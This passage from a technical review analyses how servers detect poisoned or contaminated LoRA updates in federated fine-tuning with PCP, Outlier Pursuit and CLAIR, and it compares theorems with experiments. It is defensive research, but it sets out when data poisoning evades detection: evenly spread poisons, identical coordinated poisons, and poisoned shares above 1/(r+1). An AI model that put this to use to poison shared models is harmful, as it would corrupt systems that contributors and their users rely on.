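With four rows and four columns, $\lambda$ is 0.5. Putting the poisoned column in $S$ adds 0.5 × 16 = 8 to the objective. Leaving it in $L$ also adds 8, because it creates a second singular value equal to the column's length. Splitting it, with a quarter in $L$ and three quarters in $S$, adds 2 + 6 = 8. All of these are optimal, so the output depends on where the solver stops. At $\lambda = 0.45$ the only optimum puts the entire column in $S$, and at $\lambda = 0.55$ the only optimum has $S = 0$, so the poisoner would go undetected. If a fifth contributor sends the same poison, $\lambda$ falls to $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.447, but the two identical columns add only 11.3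 to the objective in $L$, compared with 14.3 in $S$, so PCP places the poison in $L$ as if it were structure the contributors share.

The exact tie arises because the poison is equally large in every weight. For a column of $n_1$ entries, the sum of absolute values is at most $\sqrt{n_1}$ times the column's Euclidean length, with equality only when all the entries have the same magnitude. With $\lambda = 1/\sqrt{n_1}$, a poison perpendicular to the shared subspace therefore never contributes more to the objective in $S$ than it would alone in $L$, but the advantage of $S$ shrinks as the poison spreads more evenly across the weights. For a column of normally distributed entries, the contribution in $S$ is about four fifths of that in $L$. A poison concentrated on a few weights contributes far less in $S$, and PCP finds it easily.

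So the guarantees do not cover the case that matters most for a server. The server can still run PCP, and there is some precedent for using it outside the theorems. Candès and colleagues say that their theorem does not apply to the airport video, because a pedestrian's pixels are next to one another and not scattered at random. PCP still separated the pedestrians well, although it left a person who stood still throughout the video in the background. But a pedestrian covers only part of a frame, so the rest of the column is still background, while a densely poisoned update has no clean entries to work from.

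Xu and colleagues state outright that the entrywise programs fail when whole columns are corrupted. A server that runs PCP anyway can rank contributors by the size of their columns in $S$, but it should try several values of $\lambda$ and should not conclude that a contributor is honest because their column is empty. A penalty on whole columns suits the server better than the 1-norm, because the server wants to count corrupted contributors and the 1-norm is a proxy for the number of corrupted entries.

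## Identifying whole contributors instead of single entries

Outlier Pursuit, the method that Xu and colleagues proposed for corrupted columns, keeps PCP's nuclear norm and changes the other penalty:

$$\text{minimise}\quad \|L\|_* + \lambda \|C\|_{1,2} \quad \text{subject to}\quad L + C = M ,$$

where $\|C\|_{1,2}$ is the sum of the Euclidean lengths of the columns of $C$. Minimising a sum of lengths sets whole columns to zero, just as minimising the 1-norm sets single entries to zero. The column space of $L$ is the server's estimate of the shared subspace, and the nonzero columns of $C$ belong to the contributors it should suspect.

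Penalizing column length avoids PCP's weakness, because a column's length does not depend on how evenly the poison covers the weights. In the earlier example, three honest contributors send (2, 2, 2, 2) and a fourth sends (4, −4, 4, −4), which has length 8. The poison adds 8 to the objective in $L$ and $8\lambda$ in $C$, so it goes into $C$ whenever $\lambda$ is below 1. The honest columns add 6.9 in $L$ and would add $12\lambda$ in $C$, so they stay in $L$ as long as $\lambda$ is above 0.58. Any $\lambda$ between 0.58 and 1 separates the poisoner exactly. If a fifth contributor sends the same poison, the range narrows to between 0.58 and 0.71, but any $\lambda$ in it still separates both poisoners, whereas PCP at its usual $\lambda$ placed the matching poisons in $L$.

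Outlier Pursuit flags the same columns even if they are all rotated in the same way, so the server can run it with less computation. *Thresholding based Efficient Outlier Robust PCA* (2017) describes Outlier Pursuit's running time as its main drawback, because it grows with the square of the dimension, which here is the number of weights. But a hundred updates span at most a hundred dimensions, however many weights they have. The server can rewrite them in coordinates for that span and solve a 100 by 100 problem with the same answer. This does not work for PCP, because the 1-norm depends on the choice of coordinates.

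### Column incoherence

If only one column of $M$ is nonzero, the matrix is both low-rank and column-sparse, and the server cannot tell which part the column belongs to. Xu and colleagues rule out such cases with a condition on the honest updates. Let $\gamma$ be the poisoned share of the $n$ contributors. Let $L_0$ contain the honest updates, with zeros in the poisoned contributors' columns, and let $L_0 = U\Sigma V^\top$ be its singular value decomposition, with rank $r$. Then $L_0$ is column-incoherent with parameter $\mu$ if

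$$\max_i \|V^\top e_i\|^2 \le \frac{\mu r}{(1-\gamma)n} .$$

This is the second of the three incoherence bounds for PCP, with only the honest contributors counted in the denominator. Outlier Pursuit does not need the bounds that involve individual weights, because it only has to recover the subspace rather than every entry of $L_0$. Honest fine-tuning can therefore concentrate on a few weights without weakening the guarantee.

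The smallest possible $\mu$ is again 1, reached when all honest contributors take an equal part in the shared directions. If only $k$ of them have any component along some shared direction, then $\mu r$ is at least $(1-\gamma)n/k$.

### How many poisoned contributors the guarantee covers

Xu and colleagues' Theorem 1 states that Outlier Pursuit recovers the shared subspace exactly, and flags every poisoned contributor whose update lies outside it, if

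$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} \le \frac{9}{121\,\mu r} .$$

The poisoned updates can have any size and direction, and the adversaries may coordinate. The server sets $\lambda = 3/(7\sqrt{\gamma n})$, which requires only an upper bound on the number of poisoned contributors.

The middle column gives the largest share that satisfies the condition in the best case, $\mu = 1$. The last column gives the corresponding limit for any method, derived in the next subsection.

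| Shared directions ($r$) | Guaranteed by Theorem 1 | Limit for any method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9% | 50% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 33% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 20% |
| 8 | 0.9% | 11% |

Rank here means the number of shared directions among the flattened updates, not the rank of each LoRA adapter. With 100 contributors, the theorem covers six poisoned ones at rank 1, three at rank 2, one at rank 4 and none at rank 8. At rank 16, covering a single poisoned contributor would require 217 contributors.

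Unusual honest contributors make these figures worse. If a shared direction depends on only $k$ honest contributors, the bound on $\mu r$ turns the theorem's condition into $\gamma n \le 9k/121$. The theorem therefore covers one poisoned contributor only if every shared direction depends on at least 14 honest contributors, and two only if every shared direction depends on at least 27. When only one hospital treats a rare disease, $k$ is 1 and the theorem covers no poisoning. This limit is reasonable, since the server cannot distinguish that hospital from a lone poisoner using the matrix alone.

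### A limit that no method can pass

Suppose 80 of 100 contributors are honest, and their updates lie along four perpendicular directions, with 20 contributors to each. The other 20 are poisoned, and their updates all lie along a fifth direction. The matrix the server receives then contains five groups of 20, each on its own line. Calling any one group poisoned and the other four honest explains the matrix equally well, because each of the five explanations has rank 4, 20 poisoned contributors and $\mu = 1$. A method that uses only the matrix can therefore do no better than guess, with a one in five chance of being right.

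With $r$ shared directions, each honest group has $(1-\gamma)n/r$ members and the poisoned group has $\gamma n$. The two sizes are equal when $\gamma = 1/(r+1)$. Above that value, a server that looks for the smallest set of suspects would flag an honest group. For example, with $r = 4$, 24 poisoned contributors and 76 honest ones, each honest group has only 19 members. Xu and colleagues conclude that, without further assumptions about the points, no algorithm can separate honest from corrupted ones once $\gamma \ge 1/(r+1)$. The server would need other evidence, such as how the resulting models behave.

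Outlier Pursuit reaches this limit against poisoned contributors who all send the same update, if that update is perpendicular to the shared subspace. Suppose there are $\gamma n$ copies of an update of length $\ell$. They add $\ell\sqrt{\gamma n}$ to the objective in $L$ and $\lambda\ell\gamma n$ in $C$, so $\lambda$ must be at most $1/\sqrt{\gamma n}$. To keep the honest columns in $L$, $\lambda$ must be at least $\sqrt{\mu r/((1-\gamma)n)}$. Xu and colleagues proved that these two requirements are necessary and sufficient in this case. A suitable $\lambda$ exists exactly when

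$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} \le \frac{1}{\mu r} ,$$

which at $\mu = 1$ is the same as $\gamma \le 1/(r+1)$. Theorem 1 is about 13 times stricter. Some of that margin may be the price of covering poison at every angle to the shared subspace, and some probably comes from the proof.

Uncoordinated contributors are much easier to detect. Xu and colleagues tested two kinds of outlier column in synthetic 400-by-400 matrices. When the outliers were unrelated random vectors, Outlier Pursuit succeeded even with 20 shared directions and 100 outliers (25 per cent of the columns). In the worst case, no method can handle even 5 per cent at that rank, but a hundred unrelated vectors do not look like a twenty-first shared direction. When the outliers were copies of a single random vector, the method succeeded only while the product of $r$ and $\gamma$ stayed below a constant, as the theory predicts. *Thresholding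 based Efficient Outlier Robust PCA* cites a 2016 proof that Outlier Pursuit can succeed beyond the information-theoretic limit. Such a proof must make additional assumptions about the data, because the five groups of 20 remain indistinguishable.

### Noisy updates

For noisy updates, Xu and colleagues relax the constraint to $\|M - L - C\|_F \le \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ bounds the total noise. The guarantee then requires $\gamma/(1-\gamma) \le 9/(1024\,\mu r)$, so even at $\mu r = 1$ it needs at least 115 contributors to allow for one poisoned contributor. The error in $C$ can be as large as $9\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$, or $90\varepsilon$ for a hundred contributors, so a poisoned update would have to be far larger than the noise to stand out reliably.

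The method did much better in their simulations. They planted five outliers among 400 columns, with five shared directions, and ranked the columns by their length in $C$. Every outlier ranked above every honest column as long as the noise in each honest column was at most 0.3 times the outliers' distance from the shared subspace. For unrelated random outliers, the limit was 0.7. The method did nearly as well when given a random 30 per cent of the entries, which matters if contributors send partial updates to save bandwidth.

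Xu and colleagues tested their method on 220 images of handwritten 1s mixed with 11 images of handwritten 7s, without giving it any labels. All the 7s had long columns in $C$, but so did two unusually written 1s. Ranking contributors this way will probably place some honest but atypical ones near the top, so the ranking should be treated as a list to investigate.

### CLAIR, step by step

Outlier Pursuit treats each contributor as a single column. CLAIR (Collaborative Low-rank Alignment and Identifiable Recovery), which He et al. designed specifically for LoRA, instead keeps the updates as matrices and stacks them by rows. It assumes that contributor $k$'s weights are $W_0 + B_kA_k$ and that the honest $A_k$ have nearly the same row space, while the honest $B_k$ can differ freely. The server receives only an estimate of each contributor's full weights, $\hat W_k$.

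In a toy example, the base model has one row of three weights, (10, 10, 10). Three honest contributors add one, two and three times (3, 4, 0), and a fourth, poisoned contributor adds (3, 4, 5). The server receives (13, 14, 10), (16, 18, 10), (19, 22, 10) and (13, 14, 15).

The server first takes the pairwise differences described earlier, which cancel $W_0$. Of the six differences in the example, the three between honest contributors are multiples of (3, 4, 0), and the three that involve the fourth contributor have a 5 or −5 in the last position.

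It then stacks the differences into a matrix $\hat D$, with one block of rows per pair, and solves

$$\text{minimise}\quad \tfrac12 \sum_g \omega_g \|\hat D_g - L_g - S_g\|_F^2 + \lambda_L \|L\|_* + \lambda_S \sum_g \|S_g\|_F ,$$

where $g$ runs over the pairs, $\hat D_g$ is the block for pair $g$, and $\omega_g$ is a weight. The last term acts on blocks as Outlier Pursuit's penalty acts on columns, so $S$ is block-sparse. Differences between honest contributors share a row space and should go into $L$. A poisoned contributor affects every pair that includes them, which with 100 contributors means 99 of the 4,950 blocks.

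Next, the server takes the row space of $L$ as its estimate of the shared subspace and removes from each difference the part that lies in that subspace. The remainder is the residual for that pair. He and colleagues compute residuals from $\hat D$ instead of taking them from $S$, because the program does not determine $S$ uniquely. In the example, the shared subspace is the line through (3, 4, 0). The residuals have length 0 for the honest pairs and 5 for the pairs that include the fourth contributor.

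A long residual means that two contributors disagree, but the server can't tell from it which one is at fault, so it takes a vote. It keeps contributor $k$ if at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the $K-1$ pairs that include $k$ have residuals no longer than a threshold $\tau$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and a small $\tau$, each honest contributor in the example passes with two short residuals out of three, and the fourth contributor fails with none. CLAIR then refines the weights of each contributor who passed, using the others who passed.

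### What the three theorems require

Theorem 1 of He and colleagues concerns noiseless updates whose honest row spaces agree exactly. It uses a block version of incoherence. Let $G$ be the number of pairs, $r$ the dimension of the shared row space, and $U$ the matrix of left singular vectors of the honest part of the stacked differences. Then

$$\max_g \|U_g\|_F^2 \le \frac{\mu r}{G} ,$$

where $U_g$ contains the rows of $U$ for pair $g$. No single pair may dominate the honest differences. Let $s$ be the number of pairs that include at least one poisoned contributor. The theorem applies if there are constants $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 1 with

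$$\sqrt{\frac{\mu r s}{G}} < \frac{ab}{(1+a)^2}$$

and if the ratio $\lambda_S/\lambda_L$ lies in a range that depends on the same quantities. Every solution of the noiseless program then has an $L$ whose row space is exactly the shared one.

The right side of this condition is always below 1/4, so $\mu r s/G$ must be below 1/16, or 0.0625. This allows at most two poisoned contributors in 100. Three would affect 294 of the 4,950 pairs, a share of 0.059, which would be within the limit if $\mu r$ were 1. But the honest part is zero in every affected pair, so $\mu$ must be at least $G/(G-s)$, which raises $\mu r s/G$ to at least 0.063. Four would affect a share of 0.079, which is over the limit even at $\mu r = 1$.

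By the same calculation, covering even one poisoned contributor requires more than $32r + 2$ contributors in total. In CLAIR, $r$ is normally the rank of the adapters, so the server would need 67 contributors at rank 2 and 515 at the common rank of 16. These numbers are high partly because pairs are stacked, which means one poisoned contributor in 100 affects 2 per cent of the pairs.

Under Theorem 2, which adds noise, the error in the estimated subspace shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$ as the number of contributors $K$ grows, given the same condition on $\mu r s/G$. The theorem also assumes that the honest row spaces come into closer agreement as $K$ grows, and that each contributor's amount of data grows at least in proportion to $K$, so recruiting more contributors with small datasets would not satisfy it. Finally, it assumes that the honest $B_k$ vary in all $r$ shared directions.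 If every honest contributor sent the same update, the differences between their updates would be zero and would contain no information about the shared subspace.

Theorem 3 guarantees that CLAIR's vote keeps exactly the honest contributors if they are a majority and the server chooses $\alpha$ and $\tau$ suitably. In the noisy case, this holds with a probability that approaches 1. The threshold must lie above the noise and below the shortest true residual between an honest and a poisoned contributor, which must not be zero. A majority is necessary in the worst case, where all poisoned contributors send the same update, because their residuals with one another are short and they vote to keep one another. He and colleagues note that a smaller honest share could be enough if the poisoned updates differ enough.

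Theorem 3 assumes an honest majority and everything in Theorem 1 or 2, including the limit of 1/16, so CLAIR does not provably tolerate up to 49 poisoned contributors in 100. The vote works with a bare majority only if the server has already found the right subspace.

### Simulations with 40 per cent contaminated

He and colleagues first tested CLAIR on linear regression, where they knew the true weights. Each honest contributor's weight matrix was a common base plus a rank-2 update, and the honest updates shared a row space. The researchers call a contributor contaminated if its update does not share that row space, whatever the reason. They replaced the updates of 40 per cent of the contributors with random numbers spread over the whole matrix. They set the threshold $\tau$ at the largest gap in the residuals and averaged the results over 100 runs for each setting.

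Accuracy in this table is the share of all contributors that CLAIR classified correctly. Recall is the share of contaminated contributors that it excluded.

| Size of weight matrix | Contributors | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 5 | 0.980 | 0.990 |
| 10 × 10 | 10 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 10 × 10 | 20 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 20 × 20 | 5, 10 or 20 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 50 × 50 | 5 | 0.916 | 0.790 |
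| 50 × 50 | 10 | 0.920 | 0.800 |
| 50 × 50 | 20 | 0.900 | 0.750 |

Detection was almost perfect at the two smaller sizes, but at dimension 50 CLAIR missed between a fifth and a quarter of the contaminated contributors. These misses account for the whole loss of accuracy there, so CLAIR did not exclude any honest contributors at that size. With 20 contributors, for example, a recall of 0.75 means that CLAIR missed two of the eight contaminated ones on average, which lowers accuracy from 1.000 to 0.900.

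The likely reason is noise. At dimension 50, the squared error in one contributor's estimated weights averaged about 10, so the difference between two contributors had a squared error of about 20. He and colleagues drew the strength of the contamination at random from four levels in each run. By their formula, the part of the contamination outside the shared subspace had an expected squared length of 3, 5.3, 8.3 or 12, depending on the level. Recall would be 0.75 if CLAIR missed every contaminated contributor at the weakest level and caught all the others, although the published averages are not enough to confirm this. Increasing the number of contributors from 5 to 20 did not help, perhaps because each still had 300 samples.

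CLAIR still produced better weights than local training in every setting. With 20 contributors at dimension 50, the mean squared error was 10.0 for contributors who trained alone and 4.7 with CLAIR. FedAvg over all 20 contributors had an error of 213. An oracle FedAvg, which averages only the honest contributors, was hardly better at 201. The honest contributors had different true weights, so a single average fits none of them.

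### A copying task with one contaminated contributor

The second experiment used a small Transformer, the architecture behind large language models, with two attention blocks. Each input was a 64-character sequence in which one segment appeared twice, and the model had to complete the second copy from the first. For example, if "Alice" appeared earlier and the model now sees "Al", it should continue with "ice". Ten contributors each trained rank-3 adapters on 2,000 sequences. Nine were honest, and the contaminated one trained on a mismatched copying task.

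In the homogeneous version, all honest contributors had the same task, with 16-character segments. In the heterogeneous version, each had its own segment length, from 10 to 26 characters, and its own letter frequencies. The table gives the honest contributors' average percentage accuracy over 100 runs.

| Method | Homogeneous version | Heterogeneous version |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 62.94 | 75.96 |
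| Oracle FedAvg | 79.17 | 76.96 |
| Local training | 78.27 | 77.77 |
| CLAIR | 78.48 | 77.90 |

CLAIR identified the contaminated contributor exactly in both versions. In the homogeneous version, it did so using each of the eight attention matrices on its own. Results for single matrices were less consistent in the heterogeneous version, because differences between honest contributors' tasks can also produce large residuals.

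CLAIR improved accuracy only slightly over local training, by 0.21 percentage points in the homogeneous version and 0.13 in the heterogeneous version. Removing the contaminated contributor from FedAvg raised accuracy more, by 16 points and one point respectively, but contributors could also avoid the damage from contamination by training alone. When the server's main purpose is to find bad contributors, the detection result matters more than these gains.

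Two features of the set-up probably made detection easier. All contributors started with the same random $A$, which supports the assumption that honest row spaces agree. Adapters from unrelated sources would not share this starting point. He and colleagues also used different residual thresholds for the two versions, 0.5 and 0.01. A server that didn't know how varied its honest contributors were would have trouble choosing between values that differ by a factor of 50.

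### Comparing the theorems with the experiments

Both of He and colleagues' experiments fall far outside the conditions of their recovery theorem, which limits $\mu r s/G$ to 1/16. In the simulations, $r$ is 2 and about two thirds of the pairs include a contaminated contributor, so $\mu r s/G$ is at least 3.7 even with the smallest possible $\mu$, about sixty times the limit. In the copying task, $r$ is 3 and 9 of the 45 pairs include the contaminated contributor, so $\mu r s/G$ is at least 0.75, twelve times the limit. The penalties were also out of range. The theorem requires $\lambda_S/\lambda_L$ to be below 1/6 in the copying task, and He and colleagues used 0.8 and 0.4.

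The homogeneous version also fits the theory poorly because Theorem 2 assumes real variation in all the shared directions. The honest contributors in this version had the same task, so their adapters probably differed mostly by chance.

The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so CLAIR can succeed when they are not met, as it did in most of these settings. The experiments therefore suggest that the limit of 1/16 is much too pessimistic for contamination of this kind, but they do not establish a new limit that a server could rely on. For Outlier Pursuit, the exact threshold for identical poisons shows how far the guarantee is from the point of actual failure, at least for one attack. The theorems by He and colleagues include no such threshold for CLAIR.

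The simulations even exceed the worst-case limit of $1/(r+1)$, which is 33 per cent for two shared directions. This does not contradict the limit, because the contaminated updates were unrelated random matrices that could not be mistaken for a shared direction. Each honest update also used both shared directions, whereas the five groups of 20 depended on every honest contributor using only one. If the server knows $W_0$ and every honest adapter uses all $r$ directions, an honest majority is enough in principle to determine the shared row space. Any two majorities share a member, and if one of them is the honest group, that member's adapter determines the row space for both.

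CLAIR's guarantee would not cover a server with five poisoned contributors in 100 and rank-16 adapters, and Outlier Pursuit's would not either if the flattened updates had more than one shared direction. The server's operator could estimate recall by adding a few deliberately contaminated contributors to the real updates and counting how many the method catches, though the estimate would apply only to the kinds of contamination tested.

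None of these experiments included a contaminated contributor that adapted to the detector. Xu and colleagues call their identical outliers adversarial, but the outliers were copies of a random vector that wasn't chosen to evade the test. In the regression simulations, He and colleagues scaled the contamination so that its expected length outside the shared subspace was comparable at every dimension, which guaranteed a residual to detect. The contaminated contributor in the copying task trained normally on the wrong task. Even so, up to a quarter of the contaminated contributors went undetected at dimension 50.

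## What the low-rank and sparse parts contain in real updates

PCP and related methods will split any matrix into low-rank and sparse parts, even one whose columns have nothing in common. The split helps a server only if honest updates share a subspace and it is clear what the sparse part means. Several groups have measured how much real updates have in common. Researchers agree less about the sparse part, which three papers interpret in three different ways despite using nearly the same split.

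### Similarity between contributors' updates

Jhunjhunwala and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between every pair of contributors' updates in a federated LoRA run. Cosine similarity is 1 if two updates point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The original updates were fairly similar. After PCP split them, the columns of $L$ were much more similar to each other than the original updates were, and the columns of $S$ were much less similar.

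The similarity measured before the split is better evidence than the similarity measured after it, because PCP favours a low-rank $L$. If $L$ has rank one, its columns are all parallel whatever the contributors learned.

Even highly similar updates can be only partly low-rank. Suppose 50 updates have equal length and every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.5. The direction of their average then accounts for 51 per cent of the total squared length. The other 49 per cent is spread evenly over 49 further directions, so it is not low-rank, and it need not be sparse.

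The similarity probably also depends on how related the contributors' tasks are. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues contrast their result with Task Arithmetic, a method for merging separately fine-tuned models, which relies on the observation that updates for different tasks are often nearly perpendicular. Contributors to a federated project tend to have overlapping data. A matrix of flattened updates is therefore more likely to have a useful low-rank part when contributors train for the same task than when a server collects adapters made for unrelated tasks.

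### Why the A factors look alike

Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Aggregation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Federated Learning*, compared each of the two LoRA factors across three contributors. The contributors fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers tested one even split of the data and two splits that were uneven to different degrees. The $A$ factors were more similar across contributors than the $B$ factors, and the $B$ factors became less similar as the split became more uneven. Guo and colleagues concluded that $A$ learns general knowledge and $B$ learns what is specific to each contributor, so their method, FedSA-LoRA, sends only $A$ to the server.

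They support this with a calculation for a single linear layer. If $B$ is fixed, the best $A$ does not depend on the distribution of the contributor's inputs, but it still depends on the weight change that the contributor's task requires. The calculation is therefore no reason to expect similar $A$ factors from contributors with different tasks.

The $A$ factors may also look alike because they started out identical. Suppose two contributors both start with $A = (10, 0)$, and training moves one by (0, 1) and the other by (0, −1). The finished factors, (10, 1) and (10, −1), have a cosine similarity of 0.98, even though training moved them in opposite directions. Guo and colleagues checked that training had changed the $A$ factors, but the similarity between finished factors still includes their shared starting values.

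Ban and Ji (2025), in *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs*, tested this explanation by fine-tuning LLaMA2-7B on classification and summarization with varying random seeds. With the same seed, the $A$ factors were highly similar even across the two tasks. With different seeds, the $A$ factors had little in common even on the same task, while the $B$ factors were relatively similar. The $A$ factors also hardly changed direction during training. An experiment in *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models* (2024) is consistent with this. When $B$ was initialized randomly and $A$ at zero, the pattern reversed, and the $A$ factors were less similar than the $B$ factors.

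Ban and Ji also found that $B$ carries more of the knowledge that is useful across contributors. In a federated test with eight contributors, each with a different language task, they scored the models from 0 to 100 by word overlap with reference answers. The average score was 66.3 when contributors shared only $B$ and 44.3 when they shared only $A$. When the adapters had different ranks, the scores were 50.3 and 40.8, respectively.

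This weakens the case for a test based on $A$. CLAIR assumes that honest contributors' $A_k$ have nearly the same row space. He and colleagues justify this partly by citing earlier work on sharing adapters and partly by the role of $A$, which maps a layer's input to a few features. If Ban and Ji are right, contributors who start from a broadcast $A$ will satisfy the assumption largely because they started from the same matrix. Similar row spaces are then weak evidence about contributors' data, because someone training on poisoned data starts from the same $A$.

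For adapters trained from different seeds, the column space of $B$ looks like a better place to search for shared structure. He et al. note that their analysis would work the same way if the factors' roles were swapped.

### Subspaces common to hundreds of models

*The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of shared structure, covering more than 1,200 models. The researchers stacked the LoRA factors of 500 Mistral-7B adapters, each trained on a different task, and decomposed them layer by layer. In every layer, most of the variation lay in 16 or fewer directions. Adapters projected onto those directions still performed well, including on tasks that hadn't been used to find the directions. Adapters rebuilt from the remaining directions did far worse.

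This is compatible with the observation that updates for different tasks are nearly perpendicular, because the two results concern different matrices. Kaushik and colleagues looked for common row or column directions within each layer, without flattening the updates. Updates that are perpendicular when flattened can still share a row space. The Mistral result therefore supports the kind of assumption CLAIR makes, that stacked adapters have low rank. It does not show that 500 flattened updates would lie near a 16-dimensional subspace, as Outlier Pursuit would require.

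The random seed could account for some of the agreement here too. The 500 adapters came from one published collection, and if they all started from the same $A$, that alone would make their $A$ factors share directions. A similar caution applies to *Mining Attribute Subspaces for Efficient Fine-tuning of 3D Foundation Models* (2026), which describes rank-16 adapters for a 3D vision model trained on synthetic scenes with varying textures. The singular values of a matrix combining the adapters drop sharply after the sixteenth. Adapters that share one 16-dimensional subspace would produce that drop whether the subspace came from training or from a shared initialization.

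But a common seed is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Kaushik and colleagues also analysed the full weights of about 500 image classifiers from Hugging Face, which differed in initialization, training objective and subject matter, and again found most of the variation in a few directions.

The part of a classifier's weights outside the subspace can also matter. Kaushik and colleagues took five more classifiers that they had not used to find the subspace and projected their weights onto its 16 dimensions. Average accuracy fell from 91.3 to 87.8 per cent. When an honest contributor trains on a new task, the residual of their update may likewise contain useful knowledge.

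With few contributors, the server's estimate of the subspace is worse. Kaushik and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the part of the error that comes from seeing only some of the possible tasks shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of models, so halving it takes four times as many models. The theorem covers how well a shared subspace can be estimated, and they acknowledge that it does not prove a small one exists. When they had only five image classifiers of another type, projection lowered average accuracy from 90.9 to 87.6 per cent, and accuracy on pet breeds fell from 93.5 to 83.8. In an experiment as small as Guo and colleagues', "low rank" means very little for flattened updates, because a matrix with three columns can never have rank above three.

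### The sparse part as individual knowledge

Jhunjhunwala and colleagues developed FedRPCA to improve accuracy, and they consider the sparse part the most valuable thing that averaging destroys. In their example, one contributor has pictures of pandas and cats, and the other has pictures of pandas and dogs.

Suppose two contributors both learn pandas, and one also learns cats while the other learns dogs. Learning pandas changes four weights by 1, learning cats changes a fifth and learning dogs changes a sixth, so the updates are (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1). FedAvg gives (1, 1, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5), which keeps the full panda change but halves the cat and dog changes. Doubling the average restores cats and dogs but also doubles the panda part. PCP with the usual $\lambda$ puts the four panda entries in $L$ and the cat and dog entries in $S$. The server can then average $L$ normally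 and multiply the average of $S$ by a factor $\beta$. With $\beta = 2$, the result is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1), which has the full change for all three animals.

In real training the server does not know the right $\beta$, so FedRPCA calculates one in each round:

$$\beta = \frac{\|M\mathbf{1}\|}{\|S\mathbf{1}\|},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones, so that $M\mathbf{1}$ is the sum of the columns of $M$. The rule is a heuristic. In the panda example it gives 3 instead of 2. In a test on digit images, though, it led to higher final accuracy than fixed values of 2, 3 or 4.

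The main experiments used rank-4 adapters and 50 contributors, with data divided unevenly among them. The table gives accuracy in per cent, except for MRQA, where the score measures word overlap with the correct answer. Task Arithmetic multiplies the whole average by a constant.

| Dataset | FedAvg | Task Arithmetic | FedRPCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 96.41 | 96.58 | 97.15 |
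| SVHN (digits) | 91.57 | 91.49 | 92.40 |
| DTD (textures) | 51.99 | 53.87 | 55.18 |
| Stanford Cars | 62.21 | 62.60 | 63.45 |
| 20News (news articles) | 61.73 | 62.79 | 63.78 |
| MRQA (reading questions) | 62.50 | 63.16 | 63.44 |

Amplifying only the sparse part beat amplifying everything on all six datasets, so the sparse part evidently contained something useful. The gains were modest. On the digit data, FedRPCA led the next best method by 1.0 point when contributors had similar data and by 1.8 points when their data differed most. The lead was 0.1 points with 20 contributors and 1.7 with 100. With rank-32 adapters, FedRPCA was barely more accurate, but it still reached that accuracy in fewer rounds.

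The sparse part also made up a growing share of the update as training went on, because the shared signal dominated the early rounds. None of these contributors was poisoned, so a server that flagged anyone whose sparse part exceeded a fixed share of their update could raise more false alarms over time. Comparing contributors within the same round is safer.

### The sparse part as privacy noise

Malekmohammadi, Yu and Cao (2024), in *Noise-Aware Algorithm for Heterogeneous Differentially Private Federated Learning*, ran PCP on updates to which contributors had deliberately added random noise. Contributors usually add this noise for differential privacy, which limits how much anyone can infer about a single training record. Some contributors want more privacy than others, and those who train on small batches have much noisier updates for the same level of privacy. The server does not know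 how much noise each update contains.

If the server knew the variance $\sigma_i^2$ of each contributor's noise, the best weights would be easy to find. Averaging independent updates with weights $w_i$ that add up to 1 gives a noise variance of $\sum_i w_i^2\sigma_i^2$, which is smallest when each $w_i$ is proportional to $1/\sigma_i^2$. For two contributors with noise variances of 1 and 4, the best weights are 0.8 and 0.2, which give the average a variance of 0.8, compared with 1.25 for equal weights. The Robust-HDP method estimates each $\sigma_i^2$ by the squared length of contributor $i$'s column in the sparse part $S$, and sets the weights in inverse proportion to these estimates.

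The recovery theorem of Candès and colleagues, which Malekmohammadi and colleagues cite in support, does not cover this case, because privacy noise changes every entry of a column and, with 20 contributors and a model of 28,938 weights, the theorem's rank limit is below 1. Robust-HDP still worked very well when all contributors had similar data. On images of clothing, it brought the noise in the average to within half a per cent of the lowest possible level for all nine mixtures of privacy preferences. In one mixture the noise variance per weight was 7.62, against an optimum of 7.60. Weighting contributors by their stated privacy levels gave 28.29, and weighting them by dataset size gave 70.71.

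Robust-HDP needs only the relative sizes of the columns in $S$, and it can estimate each one from thousands of model weights. Independent noise also cannot be mistaken for a direction that many contributors share. A poisoned update need not be independent noise, so accurate noise estimates do not imply that the method can detect poison accurately.

Heterogeneous data made the results worse. Malekmohammadi and colleagues divided images of handwritten digits among 60 contributors, each with at most eight of the ten digits. PCP's noise estimates became less accurate, though the resulting weights were still close to the ones that minimise noise. Robust-HDP had the highest accuracy in five of the nine privacy mixtures when all contributors used the same batch size, and in four when batch sizes differed. In one example with different batch sizes, six of the 60 contributors together received more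 than half the total weight.

Malekmohammadi and colleagues explain that when contributors' data differ, the average with the least noise does not necessarily produce the best model, because a contributor with a noisy update may be the only one with certain examples. They suggest having contributors with little memory process several small batches before each step, which evens out the batch sizes but takes longer.

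### The same matrix under three interpretations

CLAIR treats the sparse part as contamination and excludes contributors who have too much of it. In the toy matrix from the first section, the four updates are (3, 4, 0), (6, 8, 0), (6, 8, 0) and (3, 4, 5), and PCP puts only the 5 in $S$. FedRPCA would multiply the 5 by a factor greater than one, Robust-HDP would give the fourth contributor a weight close to zero, and CLAIR would remove that contributor.

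The fourth contributor is poisoned only by assumption, and the matrix would be identical if the 5 came from knowledge of a rare disease or from privacy noise. If it were knowledge of a rare disease, FedRPCA would preserve it, while the other two methods would discard it. If it were privacy noise, Robust-HDP would be right to discount it, and FedRPCA would make the model worse.

A large sparse part shows that a contributor differs from the others or that their update is noisy, but not that they are malicious. He et al. use "contaminated" similarly broadly, for contributors who are outlying, only weakly related to the rest, or adversarial.

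### Honest minorities

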